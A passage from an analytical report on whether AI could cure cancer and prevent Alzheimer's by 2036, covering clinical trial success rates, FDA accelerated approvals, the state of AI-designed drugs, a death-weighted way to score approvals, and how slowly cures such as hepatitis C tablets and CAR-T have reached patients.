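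If the best result by then is a reduction of 30 to 50 per cent, prevention by 2036 will be very unlikely, though such a drug would be the greatest advance yet against the disease. A result as late as 2033 could show that Alzheimer's is preventable but would leave almost no time to make it rare.

### A simple measure, once the cause is known

Amodei suggested in his essay that a relatively simple measure might prevent Alzheimer's once scientists understand its cause. Something similar happened with stomach ulcers, which doctors blamed on stress and acid until researchers found that a bacterium causes most of them. A short course of antibiotics now cures those patients. The shingles result also suggests that a cheap measure can lower the risk of dementia even in people in their seventies.

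Genetic evidence offers some support too. In 2012 Thorlakur Jonsson and colleagues described a rare mutation in Icelanders that reduces the production of amyloid. The mutation was about five times as common among people who had reached 85 without Alzheimer's as among patients. A modest reduction in amyloid therefore seems to protect people well, at least when it lasts from birth.

But knowing a cause does not always lead quickly to a remedy. Scientists found the first mutation behind inherited Alzheimer's in 1991, and 35 years later nobody has proved that any treatment prevents the disease in carriers. Ordinary Alzheimer's is likely to be harder to prevent, since most patients also have other brain damage. AI might have found a remedy sooner, but the slow progress on the inherited disease is a reason not to assume that a lack of understanding was the only obstacle.

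Amodei's argument fits a 2036 deadline only if the simple measure works late in the process, in people who already have amyloid. Sperling describes a stage, shortly before symptoms appear, when tau spreads quickly from the memory centres to the rest of the brain. A drug that blocked this step could protect people in their seventies, and if it protected nearly all of them, a short trial would be enough to show that it worked. An American trial is already testing donanemab combined with a tau vaccine in people with early Alzheimer's, including some without symptoms, but it is only in phase 2.

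## Clinical trials and drug approvals as early signs

A treatment has to succeed in trials and win a regulator's approval before it can lower a country's death rate. Trial results and approvals could therefore show by the early 2030s whether the forecast still has a chance. They are easy to misread, though, because most drugs that enter trials fail and many that win approval help patients only a little.

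### From the laboratory to approval

Researchers usually start with a target, such as a protein that a tumour needs in order to grow, and look for a molecule that blocks it. They test the molecule in cells and animals, then in people in three phases. The company developing the drug then submits the results to a regulator.

| Stage | What it tests | Average time | Share of all drugs that pass | Share of cancer drugs that pass |
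|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, usually in tens of people | 2.3 years | 47% | 49% |
| Phase 2 | Signs of benefit, often in one or two hundred | 3.6 years | 28% | 25% |
| Phase 3 | Proof of benefit, in hundreds or thousands | 3.3 years | 55% | 48% |
| Review | Whether the evidence justifies approval | 1.3 years | 92% | 92% |
| Whole path | | 10.5 years | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The pass rates for all drugs cover 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* The times and the cancer figures cover 2011 to 2020 and come from BIO, the American biotechnology trade body. Over that period, 9.3 per cent of drugs for diseases other than cancer went from phase 1 to approval, according to Statista's *Probability of success for oncology vs non-oncology drugs in the U.S*. Phase 2 stops the most drugs because it is usually the first real test of whether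 a drug works in patients.

Drugs entering clinical trials have become less likely to win approval. In 2014, a drug entering phase 1 had about a 10.4 per cent chance of approval, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. Norstella attributes the decline partly to companies moving into harder diseases and partly to crowded markets, where a drug that works can still fail commercially if a rival works better.

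Testing has not become faster either. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) gives the newest figures, from the data company IQVIA. Clinical development took 9.7 years for drugs that completed it in 2023, 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025. Enrolling patients in a trial took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 a year earlier. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the waits between one trial and the next also grew by three months. Drugs that finished in 2025 entered trials around 2015, so these figures are weak evidence of what today's AI can do, but they provide a baseline. If AI is speeding up trials, enrolment times and waits between trials should be among the first figures to improve.

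Cancer drugs may take longer than average to test. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate of 10.8 years for the three phases of trials alone. *Estimating clinical trial success rates and related parameters in oncology* puts their success rate at 3.3 per cent for 2005 to 2018, while *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* found that 27 of 261 drugs (10.3 per cent) first tested in the United States between 2007 and 2017 had been approved. The lower figure counts each combination of drug and disease separately, so a drug that works in one cancer and fails in nine has a success rate of 10 per cent. The higher figure counts such a drug as a single success. It will probably rise, because most of the other drugs were still in development or their status was unknown.

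### Approval before proof of benefit

Since 1992 the FDA has granted **accelerated approval** to some drugs for serious diseases before there is proof that they help patients live longer or better. It bases these approvals on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For cancer, the surrogate is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink, or the time before tumours start growing again. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails.

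Surrogate measures, such as tumour growth or amyloid levels, can shorten trials by years, but they don't always predict whether a drug will help patients. In 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer, after a trial in which the drug roughly doubled the time before tumours grew. Later trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival, and the FDA revoked the approval in 2011. The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab received accelerated approval in January 2023 because it cleared amyloid, and by July its main trial had confirmed a modest benefit. Aducanumab was approved on the same grounds in 2021, but its maker abandoned it in 2024 without completing the trial meant to confirm a benefit.

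In a 2024 paper in *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each. Later trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of them, or 43 per cent. The FDA nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, sometimes because the drug had improved another surrogate measure in the later trial. Companies had withdrawn ten, and the other seven were still undecided.

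A grader in 2036 should treat a recent accelerated approval as a promising trial result. If the FDA approves a drug in 2034 because it shrinks tumours, the trial that shows whether patients live longer may not finish before the deadline. Even conversion to regular approval doesn't by itself show that patients live longer, so the grader has to check what the later trial measured.

### Faster reviews in the United States

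The FDA has made several changes since 2025 to bring drugs to patients sooner. In June 2025 it announced a national priority voucher, which promises some companies a decision within one or two months of filing instead of the usual ten to twelve. It awarded the first nine vouchers in October. In November two senior officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, outlined a route to approval for treatments tailored to one or a few patients, where a large trial is impossible. They wrote in February 2026 that the agency would normally ask for one main trial, supported by other evidence, instead of two. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) notes that the agency has also published draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their submissions.

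The voucher could shorten a ten-year path by at most about ten or eleven months, less than a tenth. It may help most with brain diseases. In older figures from Pharmacy Times, neurology drugs averaged two years from filing to approval, compared with 1.1 years for cancer drugs.

Dropping the second trial could save more time, but mainly outside cancer, because the FDA already approves many cancer drugs on the evidence of one trial. It also weakens the evidence, since by the usual statistical standard a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to help in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to help in both of two. More approvals after 2026 could therefore reflect a lower standard of evidence instead of better drugs, so a grader should not simply compare the totals before and after the change.

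Larger time savings would have to come from the trials themselves. *Modern Clinical Trials* describes designs that combine two phases under one plan, so researchers do not have to stop between phases and can include the phase 2 patients in the final analysis. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them, without separate permission from the regulator. According to *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, industry leaders told the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo that companies can start dosing patients there about twice as fast as in the United States.

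### Seven years or one

Practising doctors joined Karl Lauterbach in calling Amodei's deadline impossible, as Constantin reported. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review argued on 4 December 2026 that a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing and that no algorithm can skip this. The magazine concluded that curing humanity's ills in less than a decade was impossible.

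The seven-year figure does not support that conclusion if "curing" means approving a cure. A drug that enters human testing by November 2029 could complete seven years of testing by November 2036, so researchers have almost three years from now to find it. If the regulator's review takes another year, testing would have to start by November 2028. Seven years is also a typical time, and some drugs have been much faster.

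Amodei had answered the objection in his 2024 essay. He blamed bureaucracy for some of the delay but argued that much of it comes from evaluating drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. He argued that drugs that work really well get approved faster, pointing to the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which he said regulators approved in nine months. He considered about one year from start to finish realistic for a drug.

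He is right that large effects are quicker to prove. The formula for prevention trials in the previous section also works for deaths. Suppose half of the patients with an advanced cancer die within a year on existing treatment. If a new drug cuts their risk of death by 25 per cent, researchers need to see about 507 deaths to be confident of the benefit, which takes about 14 months with 1,000 patients. If it cuts the risk by 90 per cent, they need to see only eight deaths, which takes less than three months with 100 patients.

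Before researchers can prove that a drug works, they have to find a safe dose and recruit patients. They also have to follow the patients long enough, because three months of results cannot distinguish a cure from a remission that lasts six months. The fastest cancer approvals show how long these steps take even when the drug is excellent.

| Product | First human test | Approval | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
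| Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine | April 2020 | December 2020 (emergency), August 2021 (full) | 8 months, 16 months |
| Osimertinib, for lung cancer | March 2013 | November 2015 (accelerated) | 2 years 8 months |
| Imatinib, for chronic myeloid leukaemia | June 1998 | May 2001 (accelerated) | 2 years 11 months |
| Pembrolizumab, for melanoma | Early 2011 | September 2014 (accelerated) | About 3½ years |

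Imatinib is close to the kind of drug Amodei has in mind. In its first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients who had early-phase chronic myeloid leukemia and took an adequate dose. The FDA reviewed the drug in under three months. Approval still came almost three years after the first patient was treated, and doctors needed several more years to learn that the benefit lasted.

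The Covid vaccines are a poor guide to cancer drugs. Thousands of people were catching the virus every day, so a trial of about 43,000 volunteers recorded the 170 infections it needed within a few months. Companies overlapped their trial phases and made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and governments bore much of the financial risk. Governments could fund a cancer cure in the same way, but if relapses take three years to appear, a trial would still have to wait for them. The December 2020 decision was also an emergency authorisation. Full approval came 16 months after the first human test, longer than the one year in Amodei's essay.

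Amodei repeated the one-year figure in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Teslo wrote her article in reply. She argues that he confuses a drug's chance of success with how long testing takes. Her example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. An experiment in rats predicts so well whether a drug will work in people that 83.7 per cent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent for all diseases. But fractures are uncommon, so each trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two new osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

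The example shows that a drug likely to succeed can still take years to test. It is weaker evidence against the essay's argument, which was about drugs with very large effects. Testing a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would require far fewer patients than testing one that prevented a third of them. Teslo's stronger point is that some outcomes take a long time to appear, however good the drug is. Her objection is therefore weaker for advanced cancer, where a trial can show within a few months whether patients are dying less often, than for early cancer or for people still years away from Alzheimer's symptoms.

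About three years is therefore a more defensible minimum for an outstanding cancer drug than seven or one. The difference matters more if the first attempt fails. In his essay, Amodei assumes "a few tries", and three in a row would take three years at his pace and eight at osimertinib's. If the slower sequence started now, it would end in late 2034.

Approval by November 2036 is also the easiest deadline to meet. A perfect cure that helps only newly diagnosed patients would have to reach all of them from about September 2030 for deaths in 2035 to be 95 per cent lower (as calculated in an earlier section). The next table gives the latest date for a first human test under each assumption, ignoring any delay between approval and use.

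| Time from first human test to approval | Basis | For approval by November 2036 | For approval by September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | IQVIA's figure for 2025 | November 2026 | September 2020 |
| 7 years | MIT Technology Review | November 2029 | September 2023 |
| 2 years 8 months | Osimertinib | March 2034 | January 2028 |
| 1 year | Amodei's essay | November 2035 | September 2029 |

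The critics' objection is much stronger against the larger claim. If testing takes seven years, a cure for new patients would have had to enter trials by September 2023 to cut deaths by 95 per cent by 2035. A cure that also saved people with advanced cancer could arrive as late as the end of 2034, but it would have to enter trials by the end of 2027. If testing went as fast as it did for osimertinib, that cure could enter trials as late as spring 2032, which gives AI more than five years to find it.

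### Where AI-designed drugs stand

No regulator had approved an AI-designed drug by the end of 2025. Primack and Rychlewski's September 2026 survey of the field, *AI is not yet driving drug development*, mentions no such approval. It cites a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", and reports that very few AI-derived medicines have got beyond phase 2.

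The pipeline of AI drug candidates is growing slowly. Researchers counted 129 candidates at 69 companies in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier, according to 凤凰网's *十年磨一药被砍到两年，制药业迎来AI风暴* (2026), which retells a Reuters report. Most were at an early stage. Waqas Haque, a cancer researcher at the University of Chicago who helped compile the figures, expects a clear increase within one to three years. But he does not expect these drugs to win approval faster, because human trials and regulatory review will still delay them.

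AI seems to produce better molecules. Roland reports that 75 per cent of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed phase 1 in the latest three-year period, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. In phase 2 they did no better than the others, and too few had reached phase 3 to judge. Older figures show the same pattern, with 80 to 90 per cent passing phase 1 and about 40 per cent passing phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a convincing explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which AI can help to design. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which AI cannot yet predict reliably. The older figures come from only about 60 to 75 molecules, many of them aimed at well-understood targets, so even the phase 1 advantage may partly reflect easier targets.

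If AI raised the phase 1 pass rate from 47 to 75 per cent and changed nothing else, the share of drugs entering phase 1 that eventually win approval would rise from 6.7 to 10.6 per cent. At that rate, 129 candidates entering phase 1 would produce about 14 approvals across all diseases. Doubling the phase 2 pass rate to 56 per cent instead would raise the share to 13.4 per cent, so phase 2 results are the most useful ones for tracking the forecast.

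Individual drugs give a similarly mixed picture. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI helped to choose its target and design the molecule. In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients in China, published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 less. But each of these groups had fewer than 20 people, the trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that usually kills over several years. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which AI identified, did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

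Two treatments have gone further, though neither is clearly an AI-designed drug. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill found through a search using physics simulations and machine learning, succeeded in two phase 3 trials in 2025. Intismeran, from Merck and Moderna, is a personalised melanoma vaccine that targets up to 34 mutations chosen by an algorithm from each patient's tumour. Patients take it with pembrolizumab after surgery. In a phase 2 trial of 157 people, adding the vaccine roughly halved the risk of recurrence or death. The companies have since announced that it also delayed recurrence in phase 3. This is the most encouraging result so far for anyone hoping that AI will help cure cancer, but doctors first gave the vaccine to patients in 2017, nine years before the phase 3 result.

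Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November 2026 but has not begun any human trials, according to Newsroom America. If a drug takes seven years to go from first human trial to approval, the company would need to start trials within three years to win an approval before Amodei's deadline.

Anthropic is developing its own drugs. It has built a molecular biology laboratory and bought the biotech company Coefficient Bio, and nine of the ten largest drugmakers use Claude, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026). Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations and the company's own programmes, including work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光* reports that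 one of these treatments went from an idea to promising results in mice in under 18 months, mostly under a founder who worked alone with Claude's help. The disease it treats is not on Amodei's list. Human trials could begin in late 2028 at the earliest, so seven years of testing would end in late 2035, just before the deadline.

The partnership most relevant to cancer is with Generate Biomedicines, which wants to make CAR-T therapy work against solid tumours. In CAR-T therapy, doctors take a patient's immune cells, engineer them to carry a receptor that recognises the cancer, and put them back. Scientists using Claude redesigned part of the genetic instructions. *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a component 70 per cent smaller that raised cell activity tenfold. The more specific Chinese account reports that the cells produced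 about ten times as many receptors, killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active for longer. These are laboratory results, so they are much weaker evidence than a phase 1 trial would provide.

Other companies say AI has saved them time. Novo Nordisk told Reuters that AI had cut the rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule from about eight to three, and each round from eight weeks to four. That shortens the work before human trials from about 64 weeks to 12, saving a year. Sanofi says AI saved at least a year on an asthma drug by letting it skip a dose-finding study. Another of Anthropic's partners, Enveda, used Claude to draft a regulatory document in four hours, which normally takes about three months.

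These gains are real but small against a ten-year path, and they are reported by the companies themselves. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, told MIT Technology Review that Pfizer uses AI "for everything" and wants to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials. But he described the change as gradual and said that AI would not solve the problem in a day. Aliza Apple, who runs an AI platform at the drugmaker Eli Lilly, responded to promises to cure all disease by suggesting that AI companies cure one disease first and then talk about the rest.

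Poor results so far for AI-designed drugs mean that Amodei cannot point to a record of success, but they do not show that drugs designed in 2027 will fail at the same rate. Drugs with phase 2 results today mostly come from software that is years old, and his argument depends on far more capable systems. The first two phases of trials together take almost six years on average, so most drugs designed in 2027 will not have phase 2 results until 2033 or later.

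### Why a count of approvals misleads

Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 a year for the next five years. Even if AI doubled that number, the increase would be very weak evidence that cancer was becoming a relic of the past.

Most new cancer drugs extend life without curing anyone. Tito Fojo and colleagues found in 2014 that 71 treatments approved in the United States for solid tumours since 2002 had added a median of 2.1 months of life. If every patient who would otherwise have died of cancer gained 2.1 months from the start of next year, deaths would fall by about 17 per cent that year, because some would be delayed until the following year, and then return to their old level.

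Approvals also differ in how many people they can help. A drug for a mutation found in 1 per cent of lung cancers counts the same as one for every lung cancer. One drug can be approved separately for ten cancers, or for earlier and later stages of the same cancer, so a single discovery may be counted many times. If several companies copy a successful drug, each copy adds to the count without saving many more lives.

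### Weighing approvals by the deaths they could prevent

A better measure would ask what share of all cancer deaths the newly approved treatments could prevent if every suitable patient received them. For each treatment, the grader multiplies two numbers:

score = share of cancer deaths among suitable patients × share of those deaths that the treatment prevents

The share of deaths comes from national statistics, and the share prevented should come from a randomised trial that followed patients for at least three years. If 60 per cent of patients die within three years on the old treatment and 30 per cent on the new one, the new one has prevented half of the deaths in that time. The grader could keep small gains out of the total by giving no credit to a treatment that prevents less than a quarter of deaths over three years.

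Suppose the FDA approves three drugs in 2031. The first prevents 90 per cent of deaths from a rare leukaemia that kills 1,500 Americans a year. The second prevents 40 per cent of deaths from all kinds of pancreatic cancer. The third adds two months of life for people with liver cancer, but after three years just as many have died as would have without it. The table uses the American Cancer Society's projection of 626,140 cancer deaths in 2026.

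| Imaginary drug | Yearly deaths among suitable patients | Share of all cancer deaths | Share prevented | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare leukaemia | 1,500 | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 52,740 | 8.4% | 40% | 3.4% |
| Liver cancer | 30,980 | 4.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | | | | 3.6% |

An ordinary count would be three approvals. By the weighted score, they could lower cancer deaths by 3.6 per cent, with almost all of that reduction coming from one drug. The scores would have to add up to 95 per cent for treatment alone to meet the figure in Amodei's essay.

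When two drugs treat the same disease, the grader should count each prevented death only once. If a second pancreatic cancer drug prevented half of the deaths that remained after the first, the two together would prevent 70 per cent of deaths from the disease, and the second would add only 2.5 points to the total. The grader should also update scores as trials continue. A treatment's score should fall if patients who were alive after three years die in the fifth, because the treatment only delayed their deaths.

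Imatinib shows how demanding this test is. It is one of the most successful cancer drugs ever made, but chronic myeloid leukaemia caused only about 0.4 per cent of American cancer deaths when the FDA approved it. Even if imatinib had prevented all of those deaths, it would have cut American cancer deaths by only 0.4 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take more than 230 equally effective drugs. AI might get there with fewer if it found treatments that, like pembrolizumab, work across many cancers, but have much larger effects.

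Graders can calculate this score from phase 3 results, which companies usually publish a year or so before approval, and make a rougher estimate from randomised phase 2 trials. For Alzheimer's, they could use new cases of dementia instead of deaths, since preventing those cases matters more and death certificates are unreliable. Every Alzheimer's drug approved so far would then score zero, because none has prevented the disease.

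## How long approved treatments take to make a disease rare

An approved treatment lowers a country's death rate only once it reaches the people who need it. Amodei does not expect getting treatments to patients to be a serious obstacle. He wrote in his 2024 essay that society had held back other technologies that worked, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight, but that medicines are different because "once developed they generally are successfully deployed and used."

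Hepatitis C is a good test of that claim. The virus spreads through blood and slowly damages the liver, which in some people leads to cirrhosis (severe scarring) or liver cancer. Since about 2014, companies have sold tablets that cure about 95 per cent of patients in 8 to 12 weeks, with few side effects. A cure for cancer or Alzheimer's is unlikely to be easier to take.

### Ten years with a cure for hepatitis C

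In 2016 the world's governments adopted the goal of eliminating viral hepatitis as a public health threat by 2030. For hepatitis C, the current targets are 80 per cent fewer new infections and 65 per cent fewer deaths than in 2015. The world figures below come from WHO's *Global hepatitis report 2026*, and the American ones from CDC's *2026 Viral Hepatitis National Progress Report*.

| | Baseline | 2024 | Change | Target |
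|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, people living with hepatitis C | 59 million (2015) | 47 million | −20% | – |
| World, new infections | 2015 | 0.9 million | −8% | −80% by 2030 |
| World, deaths | 2015 | 240,000 | −12% | −65% by 2030 |
| US, estimated new infections | 44,700 (2017) | 77,400 | +73% | −90% by 2028 |
| US, deaths per 100,000 people | 4.13 (2017) | 2.25 | −46% | −65% by 2028 |

Of the 68 million people who had hepatitis C at some point between 2015 and 2024, doctors diagnosed 36 per cent and treated 20 per cent. The tablets cure 95 per cent of people who take them, so they have cured about 19 per cent of the 68 million. *Number of people treated for hepatitis C virus infection in 2014-2023* (Polaris Observatory Collaborators, 2025) uses sales data and national registries to reach a similar total of 12.7 million people treated with the new drugs in ten years, or 21 per cent of those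 infected at the start. Only about 6 per cent received treatment in the first three years.

The United States began faster. By the same count, American doctors treated about 617,000 people from 2014 to 2016, roughly a quarter of the 2.4 million adults then thought to be infected. But the number treated each year fell from 260,000 in 2015 to 142,000 in 2023. A study of pharmacy records, which leaves out prisons, found lower numbers but also a decline, from 185,677 courses of treatment in 2015 to 68,523 in 2025. CIDRAP's *Hepatitis C is curable, yet only 1 in 3 patients receive antiviral* reports that the country needs about 260,000 courses a year to meet its elimination targets, and that between 2.5 and 4 million Americans are still infected.

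Hepatitis C tablets have clearly saved lives. AGA's *Positive trends in chronic HCV mortality* reports that the American death rate from hepatitis C cirrhosis rose from 2.9 per 100,000 in 1999 to 3.8 in 2013, then fell to 2.3 by 2024. The reversal came just as the drugs arrived and is hard to explain in any other way. But new infections increased, so the disease is not becoming rare. CDC's *Hepatitis C Surveillance* notes that the agency broadened its definition of a new case in 2020, which may explain some of the increase. Whether a grader called the cure a success would depend on whether they looked at American deaths or new infections.

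### Why most infected people are still untreated

Most people with hepatitis C feel well for years, so they have no reason to see a doctor. About 40 per cent of infected Americans do not know they have it, according to POZ's *Hepatitis C treatment declined since 2015*. In nearly every country that the Polaris Observatory Collaborators studied, the number of people treated rose when the drugs arrived, then dropped once doctors had treated the patients who were already diagnosed and waiting. Some governments concluded that the infection was rarer than they had thought, but the researchers think it more likely that those governments had run out of patients who were easy to find.

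The same researchers cite evidence that even among diagnosed patients, only about a third come for treatment within one to three years without further encouragement. Worldwide, 11 million people have been diagnosed but not treated.

Price was the best-known obstacle. The first new drug, sofosbuvir, went on sale in the United States in December 2013 at $84,000 for a 12-week course. According to WHO, a full course now costs $55 to $100 in countries with access to cheap generic versions and $300 to $500 in others. In low- and middle-income countries, more people got treatment as prices fell. In rich countries, where access depended on whether insurers would pay at all, the number of people treated peaked in 2016, when prices were near their highest, and then declined as the drugs became cheaper.

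Many insurers paid only for the sickest patients at first. In 2015 Soumitri Barua and colleagues found that about three quarters of 42 state Medicaid programmes, which insure Americans on low incomes, required advanced liver scarring. In the European Union, treatment peaked in 2017, when nearly all member states dropped similar restrictions. *Hepatitis C Virus Clearance Cascade*, by Wester, Osinubi and colleagues, followed about a million infected Americans through one large laboratory's records from 2013 to 2022, and found evidence that 34 per cent had got rid of the virus, with or without treatment. The share was 45 per cent for people on Medicare, 40 per cent for those with commercial insurance, 31 per cent for those on Medicaid and 23 per cent for a group that included people paying for themselves. The true shares are probably higher, because some cured patients never returned for a test.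 *State-Specific Hepatitis C Virus Clearance Cascades*, by Tsang, Tonzel and colleagues, found that the share ranged from 10 to 51 per cent between states, so insurance and local policy clearly make a difference.

Cured patients can also catch the virus again, and there is no vaccine. In the laboratory records, 7 per cent of people who had cleared the virus later tested positive, though some may have relapsed rather than caught it again. First infections are a larger problem. Since 2020 American pharmacies have dispensed about as many courses a year as there are new infections, so treatment has barely reduced the number of people infected. Cancer is not contagious, but more than two million Americans will develop it this year, so a cure would have to reach that many people every year just to keep pace with new cases.

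Egypt's hepatitis C campaign shows how quickly a determined government can move. Egypt tested about 50 million people in seven months in 2018 and 2019, and treated 1.6 million in 2019 alone. By 2023, WHO estimated that it had diagnosed 87 per cent of infected people and treated 93 per cent of those diagnosed. It had cheap local drugs, public money and trained staff in villages. But Egypt had started treatment in 2014, and the number of people treated had already fallen by 2018 because it had not yet begun to search for undiagnosed patients. Amodei hopes AI will help governments run such campaigns, which seems plausible, but a government still has to decide to pay for one.

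### Alzheimer's infusions and engineered immune cells

The first drugs to slow Alzheimer's have reached far fewer patients. *When precision innovation meets health system realities* (Mattke, 2026) reports that only 924 people in traditional Medicare had started an anti-amyloid drug by the end of 2023. That count came early, since Medicare had begun to cover lecanemab widely only that July. Biogen later reported American lecanemab sales of about $69 million for the third quarter of 2025. At the list price of $26,500 a year, that would pay for roughly 10,000 people's treatment for the quarter. An estimated 4.2 million older Americans have mild cognitive impairment due to Alzheimer's.

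Most of those 4.2 million could not take the drug. In 2023 Rioghna Pittock and colleagues applied the lecanemab trial's eligibility rules to people in Minnesota who had early symptoms and amyloid in their brains, and only 8 per cent qualified. Many of the others had other illnesses or signs of small bleeds in the brain. If the same share applied nationally, about 340,000 people would be eligible and about 3 per cent of them would be on lecanemab.

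A patient who does qualify needs a specialist's assessment, a brain scan or spinal tap to confirm amyloid, an infusion every two weeks and several MRI scans to check for swelling. In 2017 Jodi Liu, Soeren Mattke and colleagues at the research organisation RAND predicted that such a drug would overwhelm America's specialists and leave patients waiting 18.6 months on average. The predicted rush of patients didn't happen. Mattke attributes the slow start partly to this lack of capacity, but also to specialists' doubts about whether the drugs help enough to justify their risks.

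Those doubts make the anti-amyloid drugs a poor guide to how doctors would respond to a treatment that stopped Alzheimer's completely. Demand for such a treatment would be enormous, so the shortage of specialists would matter much more. Blood tests should remove some of the delay, as should a version of lecanemab that patients can inject at home, which the FDA approved for maintenance treatment in 2025.

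CAR-T, the engineered-cell therapy for cancer, has been adopted slowly despite clear evidence of benefit. In the main trial of one version for aggressive lymphoma, 43 per cent of patients, all of whom had already failed to respond to other treatments or relapsed after them, were alive five years later. The FDA approved that version in 2017. Its manufacturer, Kite, has estimated that only about two in ten eligible American lymphoma patients receive CAR-T. Kite has an interest in portraying its market as underserved, but doctors describe the same problem.

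The treatment cost $373,000 at launch, before hospital charges. A factory has to make each dose from the patient's own cells. Only specialised hospitals can give it, so many patients would have to travel far from home and stay nearby for weeks. Some are too ill to wait. Taxiarchis Kourelis and colleagues surveyed American hospitals in 2022 about CAR-T for myeloma and found that patients typically waited about six months for a manufacturing slot, and that around a quarter died or entered a hospice first.

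### Treatments that spread quickly

Covid vaccines are the strongest support for Amodei's claim. The first Americans outside trials got their doses on 14 December 2020, and half of all US adults were fully vaccinated by late May 2021. Governments paid for the injections, and people could get them at pharmacies and sports stadiums without a diagnosis.

Weight-loss injections have spread without that kind of campaign. Gallup found in 2025, four years after the FDA approved semaglutide for obesity, that 12 per cent of American adults were using such drugs to lose weight, twice the share in early 2024. It also found that adult obesity had fallen from 39.9 per cent in 2022 to 37.0 per cent in 2025. Patients can see that they are overweight, they want the drug, and they inject it at home. But Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65 per cent of patients without diabetes stopped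 taking the drugs within a year.

The most relevant example of fast adoption is a group of cancer drugs, including pembrolizumab, that help the immune system attack tumours. Jeremy O'Connor and colleagues found in 2018 that most eligible patients in a large group of American cancer clinics were receiving these drugs within about four months of approval. The patients already had a diagnosis and a cancer doctor, the clinics already gave infusions, and insurers were willing to pay.

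| | Who needs it | Where patients get it | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid vaccines | Almost everyone | Pharmacies and mass clinics | Supply |
| Weight-loss injections | People who can see the problem | At home | Cost and supply |
| Immune drugs for cancer | Patients already under a cancer doctor | Ordinary cancer clinics | Little in rich countries |
| Hepatitis C tablets | People who mostly feel well | At home | Finding patients |
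| Lecanemab | People with early memory loss, mostly undiagnosed | Infusion centres with scanners | Diagnosis, specialists and doubts about benefit |
| CAR-T | Patients already under a cancer doctor | A few specialised hospitals | Manufacturing, hospital places and cost |

Treatments spread fast when doctors already know who needs them, ordinary clinics can provide them, and someone other than the patient pays. An infusion for advanced cancer could meet all three conditions in a rich country. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's would probably not meet the first, because doctors would have to test millions of people who feel well to find those who need it, as they do for hepatitis C.

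Amodei's claim is therefore reasonable as a comparison with nuclear power, and it is probably right about most good medicines over several decades. It is much less reliable over the three or four years that may pass between an approval and his deadline.

### Three years of uptake before the deadline

Suppose doctors diagnose 100 people a year with a cancer that kills everyone who develops it, and the FDA approves a treatment at the end of 2033. The treatment reaches 20 per cent of newly diagnosed patients in 2034, 40 per cent in 2035 and 60 per cent in 2036, and it cures 80 per cent of those who receive it. As in the earlier example of a delayed cure, deaths are spread evenly over the five years after diagnosis, and the treatment does not help people diagnosed before it was approved.

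| Year | New patients treated | New patients cured | Fall in that year's deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 20 of 100 | 16 | 2% |
| 2035 | 40 of 100 | 32 | 6% |
| 2036 | 60 of 100 | 48 | 14% |
| All three years | 120 of 300 | 96 (32%) | |

By the end of 2036 the treatment has cured about a third of the patients diagnosed since its approval. A journalist could truthfully report that it reaches 60 per cent of patients and works in 80 per cent of them. But in 2035, the last full calendar year before Amodei's deadline, deaths are only 6 per cent lower.

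If the treatment also saved people with advanced cancer, and reached them at the same pace, deaths would be 32 per cent lower in 2035 and 48 per cent lower in 2036. The 2036 reduction would be large, but still only about half of Amodei's figure of 95 per cent.

### Whose patients count

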